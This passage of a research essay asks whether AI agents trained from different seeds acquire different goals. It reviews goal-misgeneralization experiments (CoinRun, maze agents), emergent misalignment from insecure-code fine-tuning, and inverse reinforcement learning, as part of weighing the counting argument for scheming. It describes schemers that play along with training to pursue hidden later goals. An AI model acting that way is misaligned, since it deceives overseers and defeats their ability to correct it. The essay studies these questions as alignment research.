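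### How much the priors decide

Suppose that B takes ten steps to the right along a corridor and stops at the charging point. According to the agent hypothesis, a robot steps towards its goal with probability 0.9. The observer puts a prior of 1/2 on the charging point as the goal and 1/2 on something at the left end. The left-hand goal gives ten steps to the right a probability of 0.1¹⁰, which we can ignore, so

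*p*_agt ≈ 1/2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

There are two possible devices. One always goes right, and gives this path probability 1. The other flips a coin at each step, and gives it (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. If "always go right" has a prior of 1/1000 and the coin-flipper has the rest,

*p*_dev ≈ 1/1000 × 1 + 999/1000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002,

and the probability that B is an agent is about 99%. But if "always go right" has a prior of 1/2, the device mixture comes to about 0.50 and the probability that B is an agent falls to about 26%. The verdict flips when the prior on "always go right" passes roughly 17%. B's behaviour is the same throughout.

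It is hard to say which prior is right. "Always go right" is about as simple as a rule can be, so 1/1000 seems too low, but there are many other simple rules. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each device by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A prior of 1/1000 then corresponds to a program of about ten bits, but the length depends on the programming language. They accept that the answer depends on the observer and give it as a subjective probability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further, arguing that no measure of goal-directedness can be considered objective, because each one only measures how well a particular formal model fits the system.

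More varied observations make the priors matter less, and changing the starting point once can settle a question that arguing about priors couldn't. Suppose the corridor continues past the charging point, and the observer starts B ten steps beyond it. If B walks ten steps to the left, "always go right" is ruled out. Even with a prior of 1/2 on that device, the agent mixture gives the two walks together a probability about 100,000 times higher than the device mixture does.

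A sceptic can still propose a device with two rules: go right if the charging point is on the right, and go left if it is on the left. These rules fit both walks, and in a corridor the device behaves exactly like a robot with the goal of reaching the charging point.

### What if B couldn't have reached the bay?

A system may fail to do something because it has a different goal or because it can't do it. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the problem with a stone in a maze that contains cheese. The stone can't move, so it does as well at getting the cheese as any stone could, and a careless definition of a goal would imply that it wants the cheese.

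Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, deal with this by adding a condition about ability. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, through prompting or a small amount of extra training, is enough to make it do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. In their definition, a model's goal misgeneralizes when three things hold in the test setting:

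1. The model is capable of the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The condition about ability is therefore part of the definition of goal misgeneralization, not of having a goal. It matters if the new bay is upstairs and B has never used a ramp. B then drives efficiently to the charging point and earns nothing, which Langosco and colleagues would count as goal misgeneralization. For Shah and colleagues, it depends on how many examples B needs to learn to use ramps. If a few are enough, the goal has misgeneralized, but if B needs about as many as an untrained robot, this is a capability failure. Min and colleagues in effect ran this kind of test when they retrained BERT.

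Shah and colleagues use a much less demanding idea of a goal. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well without further tuning. The model needs no internal representation of the goal and no desire to pursue it, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. In one example, they prompted the language model Gopher with ten dialogues in which it had to evaluate expressions like *x* + *y* − 3, always with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered correctly once the user had replied. They describe the misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering.

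"Ask something before answering" could also be a heuristic. If any rule that amounts to doing some non-trivial task well counts as a goal, step 4 adds almost nothing to step 3. Even the BERT copy that scored 0% would arguably have the goal of labeling sentence pairs by whether their words overlap.

### Goals inside the model

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy (a system's way of selecting actions) as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals.

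Ngo and colleagues' clearest example is PlaNet, a reinforcement learning agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state of the environment from the agent's past observations and actions. The transition model predicts how an action will change that state, and the reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, uses these models to predict the total reward from each, and uses these totals to improve its plan. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, Ngo and colleagues count those outcomes as PlaNet's goals.

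With robots built like this, we could distinguish a difference in goals from a difference in beliefs by playing both robots recordings of the same trips and comparing the rewards their models predict. If B's reward model scores trips that end at the charging point highly and A's doesn't, the robots have different goals. If the scores agree but the robots predict different destinations for the same route, they have different beliefs. Ngo and colleagues point out that improving the transition model would probably reduce capability failures but could worsen goal misgeneralization, since a robot with a biased reward model would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

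Most networks don't have such neatly separated parts. A single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that the necessary elements can arise this way, but they consider it an open question to what extent existing networks plan like this.

Under the rough definition, a goal is an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about across varied circumstances. This definition falls between the previous one and that of Shah and colleagues. It requires more than doing one task well in one setting, but it doesn't require the system to predict anything internally.

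The counting argument requires a definition of goals close to Ngo and colleagues'. Carlsmith's schemer plans towards an outcome, because it scores well in training as a means to a later goal. The seeds could therefore differ widely in their goals in Shah and colleagues' sense without any of them having the kind of goal that could lead to scheming. Establishing step 4 with Shah and colleagues' less demanding definition and then using Ngo and colleagues' in step 6 would rely on an ambiguity in the word "goal".

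Behaviour may also tell us less about goals as systems become more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behavioural success is a weaker sign of alignment in such systems, because aligned behaviour may also serve a misaligned objective.

### Five readings of a disagreement

There are at least five explanations for why B goes to the charging point and A doesn't:

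- **Different goals.** B aims to charge its battery, and A aims to deliver parcels.
- **The same goal, with different beliefs or a different concept of its object.** B aims to deliver parcels but expects the bay to be next to the charging point.
- **Different heuristics.** B drives towards the yellow sign above the charging point, and A drives towards the painted floor of the bay.
- **Different capability.** B can't find its way along unfamiliar routes, and the routes it knows end at the charging point.
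- **Noise.** Both robots sometimes end up in the wrong place, and B happened to do so when someone was watching.

To separate them, the experimenter can change the obstacles, the starting point or the incentives. Once training has stopped, a new reward rule makes no difference to a robot that can't observe it, but the experimenter can change what an outcome leads to and let the robot find out. Psychologists use a similar test called reward devaluation, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes with a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenter moves the water. It is evidence of a goal if the rat stops going to the old place after very little new training, and evidence of a habit if it keeps going there. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on a similar idea from Kenton and colleagues, that an agent is a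 system that would change its policy if it knew its decisions affected the world differently.

For B, the five readings predict the following:

| Reading | A shelf blocks B's usual route to the charging point | B starts within sight of the bay | The charging point loses power, and B can detect this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | B finds another way there | B still goes to the charging point | B stops going there |
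| Same goal, different belief | B finds another way there | B delivers to the bay | B keeps going there until it learns where the bay is |
| Different heuristic | B gets stuck, or goes astray when it loses sight of the sign | B goes to the sign if it can see it | B keeps going there |
| Different capability | B gets stuck | B delivers to the bay | B keeps going there |
| Noise | Over many trials, B does no worse than A | Over many trials, B does no worse than A | Over many trials, B does no worse than A |

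No single column separates all five. A detour round the shelf is good evidence against a simple heuristic, but a robot with a false belief would make the same detour. The experimenter also has to run the same trials on A. If A reaches the bay only by following the painted floor, both robots are using heuristics, and A doesn't have a goal just because its heuristic leads to the right place.

The last column tests only one goal. If B aims to put parcels next to the charging point, not to charge its battery, cutting the power won't change what B does, and B will seem to act out of habit. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this problem about a mouse in a maze. Does it want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it run after a replacement? Each answer describes a slightly different goal, and one can always specify the goal more finely.

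This also makes it hard to say when B has a different concept of the same object. Suppose B aims for "the bay", but its concept of a bay is a place with a cable and a yellow sign. Showing B the real bay won't help, since B won't recognise it as one. In each column of the table, B would then act roughly as if its goal were to put parcels next to the charging point. We could call this a different goal or a different concept, but knowing which places B treats as bays is more useful for predicting its behaviour than choosing between these labels.

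Goals can also differ by degree. Ngo and colleagues allow for policies with several goals that interact, so A and B might both aim to deliver parcels and keep their batteries charged, but weight these goals differently. Training would then have given both seeds the same goals without determining their relative weights.

### Beliefs that look like goals

The Monster Gridworld, another example from Shah and colleagues, shows that a belief can easily be mistaken for a goal. The agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, the trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this one then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a partly misgeneralized goal, somewhere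 between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters.

But an agent with exactly the intended goal would do the same if it expected more monsters, and that would be reasonable because monsters were almost always present in its training. If the agent can learn during an episode, the experimenter could wait to see whether it loses interest in shields. If it can't revise its expectation, a false belief about monsters and a liking for shields will produce the same behaviour however long the experimenter watches.

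False beliefs can also look like incapacity. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that plan by imagining states to aim for. Most of them trusted whatever they imagined, including states they could never reach, and often behaved erratically as a result. When Zhao added a component that learned to reject infeasible targets, performance improved significantly. An observer who saw only the erratic behaviour might have concluded that the agents couldn't plan, or that they had strange goals.

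Formal work can rule out this problem by assumption. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that an agent can learn the wrong one of two goals that training doesn't distinguish. The agent in the proof is capable everywhere, and its model of the world is correct in everything except the goal. If A and B met these conditions, any systematic difference between them would have to come from their goals. In a real seed study, the experimenter has to check beliefs and abilities separately.

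### Reflexes and bundles of rules

Some reflexes look purposeful. One system in Orseau and colleagues' gridworld moves along the walls as if it wanted to avoid them. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its path better than a goal of avoiding walls does, and their calculation classifies the system as a device.

The agent in another experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to classify. It learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it lost reward at each wrong sphere and could observe this. So it wasn't aiming for reward, or at least not in a way that responded to losing it. But we can't tell from the change in incentives whether the agent had the goal of following its partner or a reflex of moving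 towards it. The agent found its way through an environment full of obstacles, which is more than the simplest reflex could do. A better test would require the agent to move away from the bot for a while in order to catch up with it.

A collection of heuristics can also act like a goal. The sceptic's two-rule device in the corridor is a small example. A much larger one is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that learned to play go, which plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of this network would mostly be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. Under the intentional stance, the network therefore has a goal, even though it is entirely reactive. Ngo and colleagues would say it has one only if it somehow predicts outcomes while reacting to a position.

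The agents-and-devices calculation favours the goal more strongly as the situations become more varied. Each new situation may require another rule, and a rule that takes ten bits to write down reduces the prior on the bundle of rules by a factor of about a thousand. This is a good reason to describe the system in terms of a goal, but it is weaker evidence about what is inside, because a network with millions of weights has room for thousands of rules, and training doesn't necessarily produce the shortest encoding of them.

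A planner and a bundle of rules should behave differently in situations that no rule covers. If someone blocks every route that B used in training but leaves a goods lift, a planner that has learned about lifts could use it. A bundle of rules would probably fail, and how it failed would depend on which rules happened to apply. Abel and Ho describe combining a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. They give the example of a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps, and starts to stretch. If B can take in such information, the experimenter could therefore tell it about the lift and see whether B uses the lift.

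This matters for scheming because a schemer has to work out what to do when it is no longer supervised, a situation its training may never have included. A model that only follows rules that earned reward in training might do something odd or harmful in that situation, but it would be surprising if those rules happened to form a strategy for gaining power.

### When a wrong goal looks like incapacity

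Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, notes that goal and capability failures are often hard to separate in practice, because pursuing the wrong goal can make a system bad at its task. One of her examples is a system that learned to predict that skin tumours photographed next to a ruler are malignant, and failed on more varied images. The system was competent at detecting rulers but couldn't detect cancer, so its failure can be described as one of goals or of capability.

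*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to tell a difference in goals from a loss of ability when the experimenter has a specific proxy goal in mind. In levels where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, it reports the policy's return under each goal. It also reports the intended return in levels where the two goals agree. A system that has lost its abilities should do badly under the proxy goal as well as the intended one. The trained policies did well where the goals agreed, and their proxy returns where the goals differed suggested that they were still able to pursue the proxy. For the tumour system, the equivalent would be to check how well it detects rulers in the new images.

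A high proxy return is evidence that a model is not simply incapable, but a model can also get one by following a heuristic. This is true even of the best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which game-playing agents run to the place where a coin or a piece of cheese used to be. Hadshar says that such examples conclusively show only behavioural misgeneralization. She quotes an interview in which Victoria Krakovna, who worked on *Goal Misgeneralization* with Shah and colleagues, says that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal" and that the system may just be following the wrong heuristic.

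Hadshar also suggests that the distinction may not matter, since a sufficiently capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal representations are. This is right for the warehouse's owner, because the parcels are in the wrong place either way. But the counting argument is about how many goals would lead a system to play along with its training, and a robot that drives towards yellow signs has no reason to do that.

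## Have agents trained from different seeds acquired different goals?

The two delivery robots have real counterparts in video games. Experimenters train an agent in a game where two goals earn the same reward, then separate the goals and watch where the agent goes. In the best-known experiments, agents trained from different seeds behaved alike. The clearest differences between seeds come from a later study that retrained one maze agent hundreds of times.

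### The coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

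The coin still had some influence. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the trained agents missed it less often.

The agent might run to the end of the level because its proxy goal is to move right, or because its proxy goal is to reach the wall that had always stood behind the coin. To find out which, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there, or turn back after overshooting. This agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

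That result favours "move right", but it also makes the behaviour look less like the pursuit of a goal, because a goal is an outcome and an agent never finishes moving right. The rule "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" describes this agent about as well, and it is close to the "always go right" device in the corridor.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it much more reliably in the test, and doing so in more levels increased their reliability further.

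A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* helps to explain why the share of such levels matters. Suppose that the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in a fraction *α* of the training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most *α* in average return. If training can stop at any policy within *ε* of the best possible return, and *α* ≤ *ε*, it can stop at this one. The theorem does not show that a given run will find this policy.

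This limits step 5, the claim that training does not select among goals. In the original levels, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so reward could not select between them until a few levels separated the two. Step 5 is therefore true only of goals that the training levels never separate, or separate too rarely to matter.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when they moved it, the agent went to the corner anyway. Even when they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, the agent still used location as a proxy, until the region was quite large.

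In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so its location was not a cue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there), which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

In a third game, agents collected keys and earned reward for opening chests with them. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent that sought keys only to open chests would have no reason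 to do this, so it seems to have responded to anything that looked like a key.

Langosco and colleagues say that the behaviour in each experiment was "consistent across multiple random seeds", but they don't give a breakdown by seed. This complicates the inference from seeds to schemers, because these experiments are the standard evidence that an agent can learn an unintended goal. If the agents from every seed run past the coin, they provide no evidence that goals vary between seeds. The same is true of Hubinger's example, in which every network sorts by colour.

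### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to identify which of the actor's actions turned out better than expected. The actor and critic share most of their visual processing.

Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned a proxy, but a different one from the actor's. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, but the actor kept running.

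The actor and the critic came from the same run, so the seed can't explain the difference between them. Langosco and colleagues attribute it to the two having different inductive biases.

Having a separate actor and critic also makes it harder to say what the agent's goal is. The actor doesn't use the critic when it chooses an action, so the agent isn't planning towards outcomes that the critic rates highly, whereas PlaNet does plan with its reward model. A study that compared critics across seeds could therefore find a difference that never appears in behaviour, or miss one that does.

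### Retraining the maze agent

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a problem with the original test of the gem and the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. Shrinking made the line disappear completely in about half the levels they sampled, but the gem in only about a fifth. An agent that can't see the red line isn't choosing colour over shape when it goes to the gem.

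They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. In the main experiments they trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

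They measured preference and capability separately. An agent's preference for an object is the share of mazes in which it reaches that object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference. They measured capability by the average number of steps an agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent takes about 4, and an agent moving at random takes 96.

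| Target in training | Choice in the test | What the 100 seeds did |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured background | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference |
| Yellow line, textured background | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line, black background | Red line or green line | Split roughly evenly; many had no strong preference |
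| Red line, black background | Yellow line or red gem | Split roughly evenly |

The first two rows come from the same 100 agents. Someone who ran only the first test would have reported that most seeds prefer colour to shape, much as Langosco and colleagues did. When a green line replaced the red one, the seeds disagreed, and most remained competent. So seeds that agree on one OOD test may still have learned different things.

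Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the disagreement by how the agents receive colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find it using either the red grid or the green. An agent that uses the red grid sees a green line with difficulty or not at all, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid sees a green line much as it saw the yellow line in training, so it goes to the line. Training rewards both methods equally, and the seed determines which one an agent learns.

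Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this explanation on black backgrounds. If it is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, since both choices come from using the green grid. The two preferences were correlated, with an *R*² of 0.56, but the researchers had expected a stronger relationship and concluded that something else was also involved.

Some agents may have learned goals that depend on shape. Agent-8894, one of the outliers on the black background, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Brightness in the green grid alone would not explain why it preferred the green line to the gem, because the gem is also bright there. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent had learned about both shape and colour, and that shape affected its choices more.

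The last row of the table is harder to explain. Against a black background, a red line is visible only in the red grid, so these agents had no choice between grids, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them not to misgeneralize. The agents split anyway, and the researchers don't explain why. In other tests, some agents trained on the red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook them for walls. If so, agents from some seeds might have avoided the yellow line because it contains green.

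### Rare seeds

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and gave each of them 11 different choices. They then searched the results for unusual agents, and found several that were one of a kind:

- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour, and had a strong liking for purple lines.
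- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.

A strong preference will show up again if the same agent is retested, because the standard error of a preference score over 1,000 mazes is less than two percentage points. So these preferences are not sampling noise, even though a search through 512 agents on 22 measurements each is bound to find some that look odd. This does not tell us whether another 512 seeds would produce an agent like Agent-439.

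The outliers also include capability failures. Agent-2875 is the clearest example, and someone who measured only its preferences might have mistaken its failure for an unusual preference.

### Another goal, or another way of seeing the same one?

Noise explains little of the split over the green line, and neither does a general loss of ability, because most of the agents still reached an object in a few steps. The remaining explanations are that the agents have different goals, that they have the same goal but different concepts of its object, or that they use different heuristics.

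An agent that finds the yellow line in the red grid is scored as preferring gems when it goes to the gem instead of a green line. But if it can't see the green line, going to the gem doesn't show which of the two it would choose if it could see both. Compared with an agent that uses the green grid, it looks more like a robot that can't recognise the bay than one that would rather be somewhere else.

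A fairer test would use objects that both kinds of agent can see. One of the choices given to the 512 agents nearly does this, because a yellow line and a white gem are both bright in the red and green grids. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred the gem while staying highly capable. The others may have had weaker preferences, but the split was far from even, which suggests that much of the disagreement over the green line came from differences in what the agents could see. The main evidence against this comes from the agents trained on a red line, since both the yellow line and the red gem were visible in the grid they had to use.

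These agents receive all three grids, so the network gets the information about the green line even if it doesn't use it. Brief retraining could show whether the agents are capable, in Shah and colleagues' sense, of going to green lines, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not run this test.

Heuristics are also hard to rule out. The agents find their way through mazes they have never seen, so they haven't memorized a route. But the mazes have 25 squares and no dead ends, and the average trip takes four steps, so a small set of rules might be enough. Reaching the wrong object earned a different reward in the test, but the agents had stopped learning by then and had no memory of past episodes, so they couldn't respond to it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that the simplified game may be too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully.

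So agents trained from different seeds differ in which objects they treat as the target. This can be called a difference in proxy goals, but the label makes little difference to predicting where an agent will go. The difference is a poor basis for claims about what the agents care about, because much of it is best explained by the agents looking for the same line in different grids.

### Preferences and training history

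Differences in training, as well as chance, can give two agents different preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the training. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them in a second stage with a different target. They tested each agent on every pair of objects from a set of 24, using 100 mazes per pair.

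Training had rewarded each agent for reaching one target at a time, so nothing forced its choices between unfamiliar objects to make sense together. Brown and Young tested whether they did by giving each object a score *s* for each agent, with

P(the agent chooses *A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

If an agent prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, no set of scores can fit its preferences. The experimenters fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, so the preferences were largely coherent. But coherence is not enough to show that an agent has a goal, because a device that drives towards whatever looks most like a cross would also pass this test.

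Shape tended to influence these agents more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues reported for the gem and the line. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even when the second target had none of the features in question. Brown and Young conclude that the values of such agents are path dependent, meaning that they depend on the sequence of training tasks. A seed study instead tests whether values depend on chance when the tasks stay the same.

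Each agent was trained with only one seed, so the results can't compare seeds directly, but they do put a rough limit on how much the seed could have affected the agents' scores. A model that predicts an agent's scores from its training history alone, using the same 57 fitted parameters for all the agents, accounts for about 68% of the variance. The remaining third includes any effect of the seed, along with the model's errors and measurement noise. The unexplained share would be larger if the training histories had been more alike, and in an ordinary seed study they are identical.

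### Language models

There is little evidence about whether language models trained from different seeds acquire different goals. Most experiments that compare seeds measure what a model writes, and a model can write about power or harm without pursuing either.

The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, then had the models complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the researchers compared these scores with those of copies of the same models fine-tuned on secure code.

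Two models became significantly more misaligned than their secure copies with both seeds, and three did with only one. The scores are less clear evidence than these counts that the seed can determine whether a model becomes misaligned. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure copies was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Both gaps were in the same direction, but only the second was statistically significant.

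The seeds might also have differed mainly in how soon they showed the effect. In the three models where only one seed showed it within the 40 training steps, it appeared after step 28 at the earliest. The other seed might have shown it a little later. One would need to train both for longer to tell a lasting difference from a delay.

Other results show that the seed can change the strength of a tendency:

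- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.
- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measures cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were stable, while others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. These are better candidates for heuristics than for goals.
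- *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs with the same reward. The effect it measures, called behavioral dependence, was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The runs differed more from each other than the two reward functions under comparison did, so a single run of each could have given a misleading result.

Training data can strongly affect the opinions a model expresses. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The share of Democratic answers in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. Among the questions on which a copy sided with either party, the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the training mixture. However, a model may not act on the opinions it expresses in a survey.

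Experiments with language-model agents come closer to testing goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested an agent that moves around a grid. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but useless objects that looked like goals also affected its behaviour. The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress in games. Nobody appears to have repeated such a test on models that differ only in their training seed.

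### How many seeds would reveal a rare goal?

Some agents don't vary between seeds. In one environment of *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), all 100 training runs of the same agent produced the same policy. In two others, all 10 runs made the same choice at the first decision. These tests used the agents' training environments, so they provide little evidence of what the agents would do out of distribution.

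Different seeds can also lead to similar responses to unfamiliar inputs. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that 15 image classifiers trained from different seeds all developed a strong bias towards matching objects by shape. Classifiers don't pursue goals, but this is another case where changing the seed didn't change the direction of a preference.

Agreement among a few seeds is weak evidence that rare exceptions don't exist. If a fraction *p* of seeds would acquire an unusual goal, the chance that *n* runs include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one seed in 512 is like Agent-439, a set of 100 training runs would include no such agent about 82% of the time, and a set of 10 would include none about 98% of the time. With two seeds per model, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, even a goal that 30% of seeds acquire would go unseen about half the time. When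 results are consistent across "multiple" seeds, training might therefore produce the same goal every time or only nearly every time.

The variation experimenters have found is also narrow. Maze agents trained from different seeds differ in which colours and shapes they treat as the target, and the tests can detect only which object an agent reaches in the current maze. These agents have different goals only in Shah and colleagues' undemanding sense. A schemer has to care about something beyond the episode, and none of these experiments gave an agent a way to show that it did.

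## Which tests of behaviour could tell goals apart?

The maze experiments recorded which object an agent reached, and many different goals could lead it there. More varied tests can rule out some of those goals. But no amount of observation can fully settle which goal an agent has, because its behaviour depends on both what it aims at and how well it chooses actions to achieve that aim.

### One choice, three explanations

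Suppose robot B comes to a junction with the charging point on the left and the bay on the right, equally far away. B turns left. Each of the following would explain this:

| How B chooses | Reward for the charging point | Reward for the bay |
|---|---|---|
| B takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| B takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| B goes to the charging point by reflex, whatever the rewards are | Anything | Anything |

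Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem arises for every policy. They define a planner *p* as a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy *π*. An observer sees only the policy, and any pair (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = *π* fits it. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns *π*. So an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function, even after learning what B would do in every possible situation.

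The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Like Orseau and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, in this case one that describes the pair. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that explain any policy:

- a planner that always returns *π*, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever *π* does and 0 for anything else
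- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation of *π* can be. If a pair explains *π*, running its planner on its reward function computes *π*, so the pair can't be much simpler than *π* itself. A few extra lines of code turn *π* into any of the degenerate pairs, so none of them is much more complex than *π*. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so simplicity can't separate *R* from −*R*.

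This assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. They were thinking of machines that infer what people want, and a sensible account of a person has to include many biases.

Orseau and colleagues' calculation seems to avoid the problem by restricting what counts as a device, which makes it favour a goal over a long list of rules. Without that restriction, "find the shortest route to the charging point and take it" could also count as a reflex, because it is a short program. We could describe everything the program does as B's fixed response and add that B wants nothing.

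Some of this ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict B. A robot that seeks the highest reward under *R* and one that seeks the lowest under −*R* turn the same way at every junction. Ambiguity is a problem when two explanations predict the same behaviour now but different behaviour later. For example, B might aim for the bay but have a fault that makes it turn towards yellow signs. That explanation fits the turn at the junction as well as "B aims for the charging point" does, but the two predict different turns once somebody takes down the sign.

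To choose between these two explanations, the experimenter has to assume something about B's competence. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour "normative", and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They think people can read each other's preferences because people share such assumptions. An experimenter with a robot can at least make the assumption more plausible by checking how well B drives when nobody disputes where it should go.

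### What varied environments can settle

Suppose we do assume that B acts optimally. Its behaviour in a single building still leaves its reward function open. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. A policy *π* is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

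(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − *γP*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

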